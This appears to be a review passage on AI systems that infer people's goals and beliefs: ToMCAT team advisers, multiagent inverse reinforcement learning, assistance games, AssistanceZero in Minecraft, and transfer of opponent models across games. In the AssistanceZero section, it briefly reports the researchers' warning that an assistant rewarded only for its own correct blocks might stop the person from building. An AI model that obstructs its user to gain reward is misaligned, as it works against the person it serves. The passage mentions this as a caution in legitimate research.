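Beating chance was easy on some tests. Accuracy in predicting the final score was one minus the ratio of the typical error to the average score, and Freeman and colleagues set chance accuracy at zero. Suppose scores average 400 points with a standard deviation of 100. An agent that knew nothing about the team and always predicted 400 would then have an accuracy of 0.75. On the room test, the chance baseline was a coin toss, which an agent could beat by knowing only how often players enter marked rooms.

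The agents were furthest behind people on the legend and room tests, which depend most directly on false beliefs. During a mission, they improved on the legend test as players put down more markers, but they did not reliably improve on the map test, probably because players often ignored their maps and so revealed little about them. The comparison with people is imprecise because the human baseline came from only two or three people, who worked from video and audio while the agents received a log of game events. Huang et al. (2023) propose human observers as a benchmark for such agents, but people can find these inferences very hard. In Li and colleagues' study, the majority of observers were right about the maps only 20% of the time.

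### Did the advice help?

In a later experiment, agents advised teams during the mission. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, tested an agent that received measures of teamwork from other groups' software, such as the players' effort, their trust in each other and how many requests they had left unanswered. It had no information about victims or rubble. The agent used these measures to estimate the team's coordination and motivation, then chose the message most likely to help, such as congratulating a player or pointing out that someone was ignoring a teammate. The researchers set the strengths of the links in the agent's model by hand, with what they call "a great deal of guesswork".

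The 13 teams with this agent had the worst mission scores and were the worst at finishing tasks they had started, but had the best score for collective effort. They had also tended to score lower on game skills beforehand, and their agent gave less advice than any other adviser. Across the whole experiment, even a human adviser did not significantly improve performance compared with no adviser, which suggests good advice was hard for both humans and agents to give in this task.

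Pynadath and colleagues also compared behaviour before and after each message. After the agent pointed out that a player was ignoring requests, the player did so less often in 12 of 18 missions. If each mission had an even chance of improving, at least 12 of 18 would improve about 12% of the time. The agent also stepped in when the problem was already bad, so some improvement was likely anyway. After the agent reminded the team to help a player with many unanswered requests, the problem improved in only 2 of 20 missions, but unanswered requests may pile up as a mission goes on. To find out what effect the messages had, the researchers would have to withhold some of them at random.

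*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* also reports mixed results, with some evidence that socially intelligent advisers improved performance, but also negative outcomes from how they gave advice and tried to motivate people. Asking teams how well they worked together may not show whether advisers help, because *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* finds that teams' answers depended strongly on how well they had performed.

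### Inferring each team member's rewards

An adviser that knew what each player valued could predict more than which players will misread a marker. But a player's choices also depend on what she expects her teammates to do. For example, a medic who stands still may be waiting for a teammate she expects to help with a victim, or she may not care about the mission.

In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) infer the rewards of several agents at once without assuming, as most earlier methods did, that the agents know each other's rewards. Their method starts with a list of candidate reward profiles, such as "cares about the task" and "cares about helping teammates". After every action, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each profile for each team member. These probabilities are meant to represent what the member's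 teammates believed about him at that moment.

The method then fits each member's rewards separately. It simulates how the member would behave with a given set of reward weights if the teammates acted according to those beliefs. It compares how often the simulated and real members did each thing, and adjusts each weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (observed count − simulated count)

where α sets the size of the step. If the real medic treats three victims per mission and the simulated one treats two, the weight on treating victims goes up.

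The beliefs in the first stage are those of an ideal onlooker who has the right list of profiles. A real teammate may have been busy elsewhere or drawn a different conclusion, and the second stage would then explain the teammate's behaviour with the wrong rewards.

Wu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated teams of two, a medic and an explorer, who moved around a small grid rather than through Minecraft. Because the teams were simulated, the inferred weights could be compared with the true ones. The last three columns of the table correspond to different assumptions about the other team member.

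| Reward for | True weight | Teammate's true rewards | True, opposite or random | Random, task or social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: treating victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Medic: waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Explorer: searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
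| Explorer: going to a medic who calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The inferred weights are often far from the true ones, even when the method is given the teammate's rewards. The medic appears to value waiting about as much as evacuating victims, although she waits because evacuation takes two people. Wu and colleagues point out that different rewards can produce similar behaviour. Agents with the inferred weights did behave much like the originals, even when the true profile was missing from the list.

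The choice of candidates still matters a great deal. When the method always assumed that the teammate wanted the opposite of what it wanted, the weights never settled. The paper's introduction attributes this failure to including opposite profiles, but the fourth column shows that including one didn't cause it when the true profile was also on the list, because the first stage soon ruled out the opposite one. With real people, nobody knows whether the list contains a profile close to the true one.

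When people care about each other, a passive observer has the further problem of telling whether someone helps for his own enjoyment or for the other person's sake. Suppose an explorer goes to a medic who calls for help, and the rescue is worth 2 to him. He may enjoy rescues for their own sake, or the rescue may be worth 4 to the medic and he may care half as much about her reward as about his own. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* that watching people in different groups can separate such explanations, provided the groups lead to sufficiently different situations. For example, if the explorer also goes to a medic who gains nothing from the rescue, he probably isn't doing it for her.

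### When the observer joins in

An AI that takes part in a task can look for such evidence itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game for this purpose, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the reward

R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

where θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value, which it updates from what the person does. The robot is not supposed to adopt the person's desires as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to fetch coffee, not to want some.

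In an assistance game, the person has a reason to reveal her preferences, unlike the fruit buyer in Alon and colleagues' maze, who had a reason to hide his from someone who wanted to know them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

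Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects her to choose whatever is worth most to her right away will conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore gives her 0.02 less at first but 4.1 more from what the robot makes.

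When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), which equals the 51 she gets from one of each followed by 50 of each.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people simply pursue their rewards, but a robot that learns this way should expect people to break that assumption in order to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person showing a robot around a grid. The robot did better later if the person visited several rewarding places instead of going straight to the best one and staying there. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the person was fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot learns nothing from people if it assumes they act at random, and if it assumes they act perfectly, many different rewards may predict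 the same path.

Because θ is the only thing the robot doesn't know, the best joint plan is the solution to a POMDP, and the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ. This POMDP is still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person knows everything, and removed the need to assume that she is perfectly rational. Even so, games of this kind stayed small, usually with around ten possible goals or fewer.

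### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled the idea up to a Minecraft game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house as a transparent overlay and starts building. The assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Every change that brings the building closer to the plan earns both of them a point, and every change in the wrong direction costs them one. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed.)

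If the assistant places a block that is right with probability p, it gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it should place the block only if p is above one half. Early in training its guesses are mostly wrong, so building loses points. An assistant trained with a standard trial-and-error algorithm therefore learned to do almost nothing. Even after much tuning, it built only 7% of the house.

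AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level and chooses moves by simulating what might follow. Unlike AlphaZero, which is given the rules for winning, the assistant has to infer the person's plan, so its neural network also predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. To evaluate an action, the assistant simulates the person's likely response and averages the reward over the possible plans. For example, if an empty position should contain wood with probability 0.7, glass with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.2, placing wood there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

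Training an assistant takes far more games than people could play, so it needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several ways of simulating them. After three minutes, real people had finished 25% of the house. Simulated people that only maximised reward had finished about 80%, and those that only imitated the recordings had finished about 9%. Those that combined planning and imitation had finished 26%, although the researchers had chosen the simulation's settings partly to match human speed. Assistants trained with the combined simulation were the best, and those trained with simulated people that only maximised reward were the worst.

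The table shows how different assistants performed with the combined simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action and does it | 89.8% | 240 | 2% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26% |

An assistant that does what the person was about to do can get in the way, while AssistanceZero can finish one side of a roof as the person works elsewhere. But the imitating assistant had few examples to learn from, because a human assistant took part in only half of the 18 recorded sessions. More examples might have narrowed the gap between it and AssistanceZero.

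In the user study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in an order that varied between people. They did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-tailed). The paper's text calls the gap between AssistanceZero and the human expert sizeable, which is more accurate than the phrase "nearly as helpful" in one caption.

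### What an observer can learn, and what mistakes cost

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. A passive observer would have had to wait until the person showed how high the walls should be. ToMCAT had this difficulty with players who rarely used markers. The rescue players also had no reason to help ToMCAT, because they put markers down for their teammates, whereas a person with an assistant benefits from making the goal clear.

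When an assistant helps build, its mistakes become part of the building. A wrong block does little harm, because the person can remove it in one action and the assistant learns something from the removal. Some of the work, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it, is also safe under almost any plan. In contrast, sending an engineer to the wrong end of a collapsed building would waste minutes of a 15-minute mission, and the team might never find out that the advice was wrong.

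An observer's mistake does no harm until somebody acts on it, and then Beaumaster and Schrater's rule from the previous section applies. If ToMCAT is right 65% of the time, telling the team whose legend is different is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does less than about 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If it is right 41% of the time, the limit is 0.7 times. But an adviser that suspects a misunderstanding can instead ask all three players to read out their legends, which takes a few seconds and is useful no matter whose legend is different.

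An assistant that really shares the person's reward has a reason to hold back when it is unsure. But in one attempt to improve the standard algorithm, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed correctly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Even with the right reward, the assistant can only consider goals that its model allows. Its test houses were new, but they came from the same collection as its training houses, and the plan never changed during a game. If a person broke a wall because she had changed her mind, the assistant would treat this as correcting a mistake in the original plan.

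## Carrying a model of another agent into a new task or team

AssistanceZero was given new houses, but its task and the kind of partner it worked with never changed. People use what they learn about each other much more widely. Suppose the teammate has searched buildings with the rescuer for a month and knows that he expects her to keep to whichever side she took last. This may still help her when the two of them search a flooded mine, a new task with the same partner. If another rescuer takes his place, the task is the same but the partner is new, and how much of her knowledge still applies depends on how much of it was about him and how much was about searching buildings. If a robot takes his place, her ideas about people may not apply to it. An engineer could also build her way of working out what colleagues want into the robot, which would then use it with tasks and colleagues she has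 never encountered.

Studies of people provide good evidence only for the first case, a new game with the same partner. Most of the evidence about new partners comes from simulations. No known study directly tests whether a model of a human partner carries over to an AI, or whether a model of human inference still works when a machine uses it in a new task.

### The same opponent in a new game

Guennouni and Speekenbrink (2022) had 52 people play three games in a row, 50 rounds each, against the same computer opponent, and told them it was a computer. The first game was rock-paper-scissors. The second, fire-water-grass, is the same game with different names, where water beats fire, grass beats water and fire beats grass. In the third, both players picked a number from 1 to 5, and a player won by picking exactly one more than the other, with 1 beating 5. A win scored 1, a loss −1 and a tie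 0.

Some participants faced a level 1 opponent, which expected them to repeat their last move. If a participant has just played rock, the opponent plays paper, so she should play scissors. If she has just played fire, it plays water, so she should play grass. If she has just played 3, it plays 4, so she should play 5. Knowing that the opponent expects her to repeat herself gives her the right move in all three games. A participant who had learned only to play scissors after rock would have to learn new responses in each of the other games.

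The others faced a level 2 opponent, which expected them to play whatever would beat its last move. If it has just played rock, it expects paper and plays scissors, so the participant should play rock. Both opponents chose at random in 10% of rounds, so even someone who understood them perfectly would average 0.9 points per round.

The best evidence of transfer is people's scores early in each game, before they could have learned much about it. The opponent's first move was random, so the researchers used scores from rounds 2 to 6.

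| Game | Points per round, rounds 2–6 | 95% confidence interval | Points per round, whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Fire-water-grass | 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Numbers | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.31 |

Participants started the second and third games with an advantage, although a modest one compared with the possible 0.9.

Participants might have earned their early scores without thinking about what the opponent believed. Guennouni and Speekenbrink point out that copying the level 2 opponent's last move beats it in rock-paper-scissors, whatever the moves are called. But copying fails in the numbers game. If the opponent has just played 3, it expects 4 and plays 5, so copying the 3 only ties. The early scores in the numbers game are therefore more convincing than those in fire-water-grass. Even so, a participant could beat the level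 1 opponent in all three games by always going two steps up from their own last move.

In a second experiment, another 50 people played both opponents in every game, and a penalty shoot-out replaced the numbers game. Early scores in the later games were again above chance, at 0.36 and 0.19 against the first and second opponents in fire-water-grass and 0.30 and 0.28 in the shoot-out. The shoot-out looks less like rock-paper-scissors, but it may be easier to win without understanding the goalkeeper. The level 1 goalkeeper dives where the participant last shot, so anyone who avoids shooting the same way twice in a row will beat it. The level 2 goalkeeper avoids the side it last dived to, so participants can again win by copying its last move.

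### Reasoning first, habit later

The researchers compared several models of how participants learned. In the Bayesian model, a participant infers the opponent's level from its moves, much as in Buergi and colleagues' model. One version of the Bayesian model carries the resulting probabilities into the next game, and another starts each game with all levels equally likely.

The main alternative was reinforcement learning, which learns which moves are rewarded after each combination of previous moves. It has nothing to carry over to a game with new moves, because what it learned about "rock" does not include "fire".

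Over whole games, reinforcement learning was the best-fitting model for the most people, followed by random play, and the Bayesian models were best for few. But the Bayesian model with transfer usually predicted choices better than reinforcement learning in the first rounds of the later games before falling behind, which suggests that people did transfer something. The exception was the first stage of the shoot-out, where reinforcement learning was better from the start. In both experiments, a model that let people switch between strategies fitted better than one that did not.

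Guennouni and Speekenbrink had not predicted the switch. They suggest that people reason about the opponent when a game is new, then rely on habits that take less effort once they have enough experience. This seems reasonable, and it means an experiment that measures only average scores or overall fit could miss the transfer.

It is less clear whether a model of a more sophisticated opponent is harder to carry over. *Transfer of learned opponent models in repeated games*, a conference paper on the same research, reports that transfer depended on the opponent's sophistication. The fuller account reports no such difference in the first experiment and only some sign of one in the second, where transfer to the shoot-out may have been easier with the level 1 opponent.

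Everyone played the games in the same order, so part of the advantage could also come from practice. In the second experiment, participants already scored 0.14 in the early rounds of rock-paper-scissors against their second opponent, whom they had never met. The researchers found no reliable difference between first and second opponents overall, which counts against a large effect of practice. A stricter test would use a new opponent for the later games. If people did just as well, they must have learned something about the games rather than about their old opponent.

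### Knowing the player or knowing the game

Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016), in *Game-Specific and Player-Specific Knowledge Combine to Drive Transfer of Learning Between Games*, designed an experiment of this type. People would play two games in a row, either keeping the same scripted partner or switching to a different one for the second game. Any benefit that remained with a new partner would come from knowledge of the game, and any extra benefit from keeping the same partner would come from knowledge of the player. Their computer model predicted some transfer in both cases and more with the same partner. The paper reports only these simulated predictions, and no results from people seem to have followed.

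The two games were the prisoner's dilemma and the chicken game. The same researchers had already used them with 320 people in *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior within and between Two Games* (2016), with these payoffs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one defects | Defector 4, other −4 | Defector 4, other −1 |
| Both defect | −1 each | −4 each |

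In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do best by always cooperating. In chicken, they do better by taking turns to defect, which earns each of them an average of 1.5 points per round. A player who keeps cooperating after moving from the prisoner's dilemma to chicken has noticed a surface similarity between the games, but if she starts taking turns, she has carried over something more abstract, perhaps confidence that her partner will return a favour.

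There is some evidence that people carry their models of each other into new tasks. Juvina, Lebiere and colleagues (2012), in *Generalization of Learning in Games of Strategic Interaction*, found that people did better at a game if they had played a different one first, and that reciprocal trust was a key part of the explanation. In later work by Juvina's group, pairs took turns more often in the game of chicken if they had played the prisoner's dilemma first.

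The 320 people did not. They believed their partner was another online worker, but it was a script based on tit-for-tat, with some random cooperation or defection added. With the more trustworthy version of plain tit-for-tat, participants took turns in 19% of rounds when chicken came first and 15% when it came second. A script might be a poor partner for building trust, but the result may instead come from other changes Collins and colleagues made. They cut the games from 200 rounds to 50, changed the payoffs and paid people for their points.

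One comparison seemed to show transfer. With a less trustworthy tit-for-tat partner, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma averaged 16% when people played it first and 30% when they played it after chicken. The article attributes the difference to the games' surface similarity. However, it later gives an average of 15.45%, not 30%, for the same 20 people in the same game. The two figures should match, and if the lower one is correct, there was no transfer.

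Participants who trusted their partner more after the first game cooperated more in the second, though trust explained only 10% of the variation. Even this may not be transfer, because the partner played the same way in both games. A participant may have cooperated in the second game because the partner was treating her well at the time. Changing the partner between games, as in the planned experiment, would help show whether trust carried over.

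The researchers' model carries trust over as a running score, which rises whenever the partner cooperates and falls whenever he defects. While the score is positive, the model's reward includes both players' payoffs, minus what the partner earned in the previous round. If trust has gone and attempts to rebuild it have failed, the reward is the amount by which the model's own payoff exceeds the partner's. The model therefore enters the second game with changed rewards as well as some memory of the partner's moves. Across 16 conditions, its predictions correlated at 0.66 with people's behaviour, compared with 0.50 for the best version without trust.

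Players can also improve at new games without modelling anyone. *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games* (Spiliopoulos, 2015) simulates agents whose neural networks map a game's payoffs directly to their own move. These agents train on one class of games and then play others, so what they transfer cannot be knowledge of a particular player.

Cooper and Kagel's *Lessons Learned* (2003) found that a meaningful context helped people apply what they had learned in one game to another, apparently because they could see what the game was about. Pairs who could discuss the game also did better than expected if each pair had relied on its better member.

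### Learning to defend by attacking

A player who changes sides also needs to distinguish features of the game from features of the other player. In *Learning to Defend by Attacking (and Vice-Versa)*, Malloy and Gonzalez (2023) simulated a security game in which a defender protects one of two assets and an attacker chooses one to attack. An attacker who picks the undefended asset gains its value, and the defender loses the same amount. Otherwise, neither gains or loses anything.

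Suppose the assets are worth 60 and 40. If the defender protects the larger one with probability p, attacking it earns 60 × (1 − p) on average, and attacking the smaller one earns 40 × p. These are equal at the Nash equilibrium, where p is 0.6 and the attacker earns an average of 24 per round while attacking the larger asset only 40% of the time. If he became the defender and protected the larger asset only 40% of the time, an opponent who always attacked it would earn 60 × 0.6 = 36 per round instead of 24. His old habits would not help him in the new role, but what he has learned about defenders might.

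Malloy and Gonzalez's agent bases its choices on memories of earlier rounds, which fade with time. It also remembers its opponent's moves and uses them to predict the next one. The agents played 50 rounds as attacker or defender, then switched roles for another 50. An agent that attacked first spent those rounds predicting the defender's moves, and after the switch it used the same predictions to choose what to defend.

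The trained agents then faced opponents they had never met, drawn from 1,000 randomly varied versions of each of three designs. As defenders, agents that predicted their opponents earned more on average than agents that did not (p < 0.001), except against opponents that learned from memory but did not predict. Against those, a plain memory-based agent did slightly better. The predicting agents also did best as attackers.

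These results support the idea that modelling an opponent prepares an agent for the opponent's role, but they come only from simulation. An agent that defends by imitating the defender it used to face will also copy that defender's mistakes. The rival agents had no comparable model, since the researchers inverted those agents' strategies when the roles changed. No agent defended for all 100 rounds, so the experiment does not show that attacking is better preparation than more practice at defending. For evidence from people, Malloy and Gonzalez cite research on cross-training, in which team members improve at their own jobs after learning each other's.

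Language models can improve against a familiar opponent without becoming equally good against a new one. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, on examples of play, and the model did better against the kind of opponent used in training. Its success against two opponents unseen in training, a deeper-reasoning one and GPT-5.4, depended on which role it played. For similar reasons, agents trained by self-play in the game Overcooked struggled to coordinate with partners they hadn't trained with.

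### From a human partner to an AI

People often expect different things of machines and people, so they might not apply their model of a human partner to a new partner they are told is an AI. Researchers could test this by having people learn to predict an opponent they believe is human, then introducing a second opponent that plays in exactly the same way. They would tell half the participants that the second opponent was another person and the other half that it was an AI. If early scores against the second opponent were lower with the AI label, people would be applying less of what they had learned.

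*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports the closest experiment, though it measured something slightly different. Participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot, which the researchers labelled as either a human or an AI. In each round, every member received 100 tokens and could put any number of them into a shared account. The total grew by half and the four members shared it equally, so each member got back only 0.375 tokens for every token they put in. Participants saw the group's total but not what each member had given.

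The label made little difference to what the 236 participants contributed. An equivalence test put any effect at less than five tokens. Each participant then played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone from the group, and the researchers again found no difference between those who had played with a supposed AI and those who had not.

This suggests that people do not abandon a group's habits of cooperation because one member was an AI. But participants could not see what the AI itself had done, so they had little chance to form a model of it. The evidence from the final game is also weaker than that on contributions, because with about 118 people per label and one yes-or-no choice each, a difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected.

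People who move from a human partner to an AI may bring beliefs about AIs in general rather than about any one partner. Jiang (2025) designed a partner-selection game to study such beliefs. Players exchanged text messages with two candidates before choosing one, and the candidates were anonymous and changed each round. Players could therefore learn how far to trust the population, but could not build up trust in an individual. Someone who has met one unreliable robot may distrust the next because they now distrust robots in general or because they carry over their view of the first, so an experiment on transfer would also need to separate the two.

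### Taking people's rewards into a new situation

A machine that learns from people can likewise carry over either a copied policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, or the rewards it has inferred from their behaviour, which it then uses to plan its own actions.

Suppose a cook gets a reward of 6 for putting an onion in her own pot and 4 for giving one to her neighbour, and loses 1 for each step she takes. If the pot is one step away and the neighbour's counter is five, her total is 5 for cooking and −1 for sharing. In a new kitchen with these distances reversed, it is 1 for cooking and 3 for sharing. A robot that had learned her rewards would start sharing in the new kitchen, while one that had copied her policy of filling the pot would keep cooking.

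Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with altruism. In their study, 300 people in the United States (190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino) played a version of Overcooked in which each cook had a separate score. In the first round, the participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk much further for theirs. The participant could help by leaving onions on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time away from cooking. Participants did not know that the other cook was a bot.

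In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the groups overlapped considerably. The difference was not significant in the final round. Participants whom the bot had helped between these rounds shared significantly more than before, so their behaviour in the first round was hardly a fixed trait of either group.

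Using inverse reinforcement learning, the researchers inferred a set of rewards for each group. Both groups valued onions in their own pot highly, but the Latino group's rewards put more weight on the other cook having an onion and on there being an onion on the bridge. Oliveira and colleagues then applied the rewards to six new kitchens without further training. They compared how highly each set of rewards rated examples of sharing and cooking:

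sharing ratio = average reward while sharing / average reward while cooking

The ratio was higher with the Latino group's rewards in every kitchen. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the measure does not count how many onions an agent gives away. Rewards that put more weight on helping should give sharing a higher value in most kitchens.

The harder test involved money instead of cooking. At each step, an agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Both had random expenses averaging 1.2 units per step. The donor's irregular salary averaged about 1.25 units per step and the poorer agent's about 0.25, so the donor had almost nothing to spare. The donor's rewards came from the Overcooked players, plus a penalty for running out of money. It learned when to donate by trial and error.

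The agent with the Latino group's rewards donated more often than the one with the White group's rewards. Both tended to donate more when they had more money and the other agent had run out. The difference between them remained when the researchers changed the game's length and expenses, so in this sense the learned rewards carried over to a new situation.

But the researchers themselves matched "the other cook has an onion" to "the other agent has the resource", and "onions in the pot" to "I have the resource". The agent could not have learned these matches from the cooking task. The researchers also never asked people to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino participants would donate more in it. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that if those participants didn't donate more, the agent would have drawn the wrong conclusion about them.

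### When learned rewards mislead

A learned reward transfers well to a new task only if it captures what people valued, and one task may not reveal this. The bot in the kitchen called for help whenever it passed the bridge with empty hands. A participant who gave it an onion may have wanted it to have one, or may have found it hard to refuse a request. She may also have hoped for something in return, which is an expectation rather than a reward. All three motives would produce the same behaviour in the kitchen, but in a donation game where the other player neither asks nor repays, only the first gives her a reason to donate. Recordings from several tasks would help to distinguish them.

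What people value can also change with the setting. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study of Maasai men, who played a trust game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The payoffs were presumably unchanged, so a machine that had learned the men's rewards from one version would have been wrong about the other.

A machine that works alongside people needs to know their habits and limitations, even if it has inferred their rewards correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated builders, for example, worked much faster than real people when they planned purely for reward. In a familiar task, a policy copied from people's behavior may predict them better than a model of their rewards, because it includes those habits.

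### Human inference inside a machine

Inferring a person's rewards is different from reproducing how people infer each other's rewards. Yu and colleagues came close to reproducing this process when they trained their Belief-AI with simulated partners who inferred its goal from its moves. They tested it with real people, but only in the same kind of grid game. To test transfer directly, researchers would keep the model of human inference unchanged, give the machine a different task, and check whether new partners did better with this machine than with one that lacked the model.

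*General Social Agents* (2025) tests whether models of people's choices carry over to new games. The researchers gave GPT-4o instructions based on theories of human behaviour and adjusted a mixture of three of the resulting agents. They then applied the same mixture to 20 more complicated games, in which one player's move could affect the other's options. In 31 of the 40 decisions, the mixture's choices were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o without the instructions. For the first player, however, GPT-4o's share of "left" choices without the instructions differed from people's by an average of 52 percentage points, so the mixture could beat it without being very accurate. The agents also did not play with anyone, so the study does not show whether the mixture would make a good partner, who has to notice when a particular person departs from the average and work out why.
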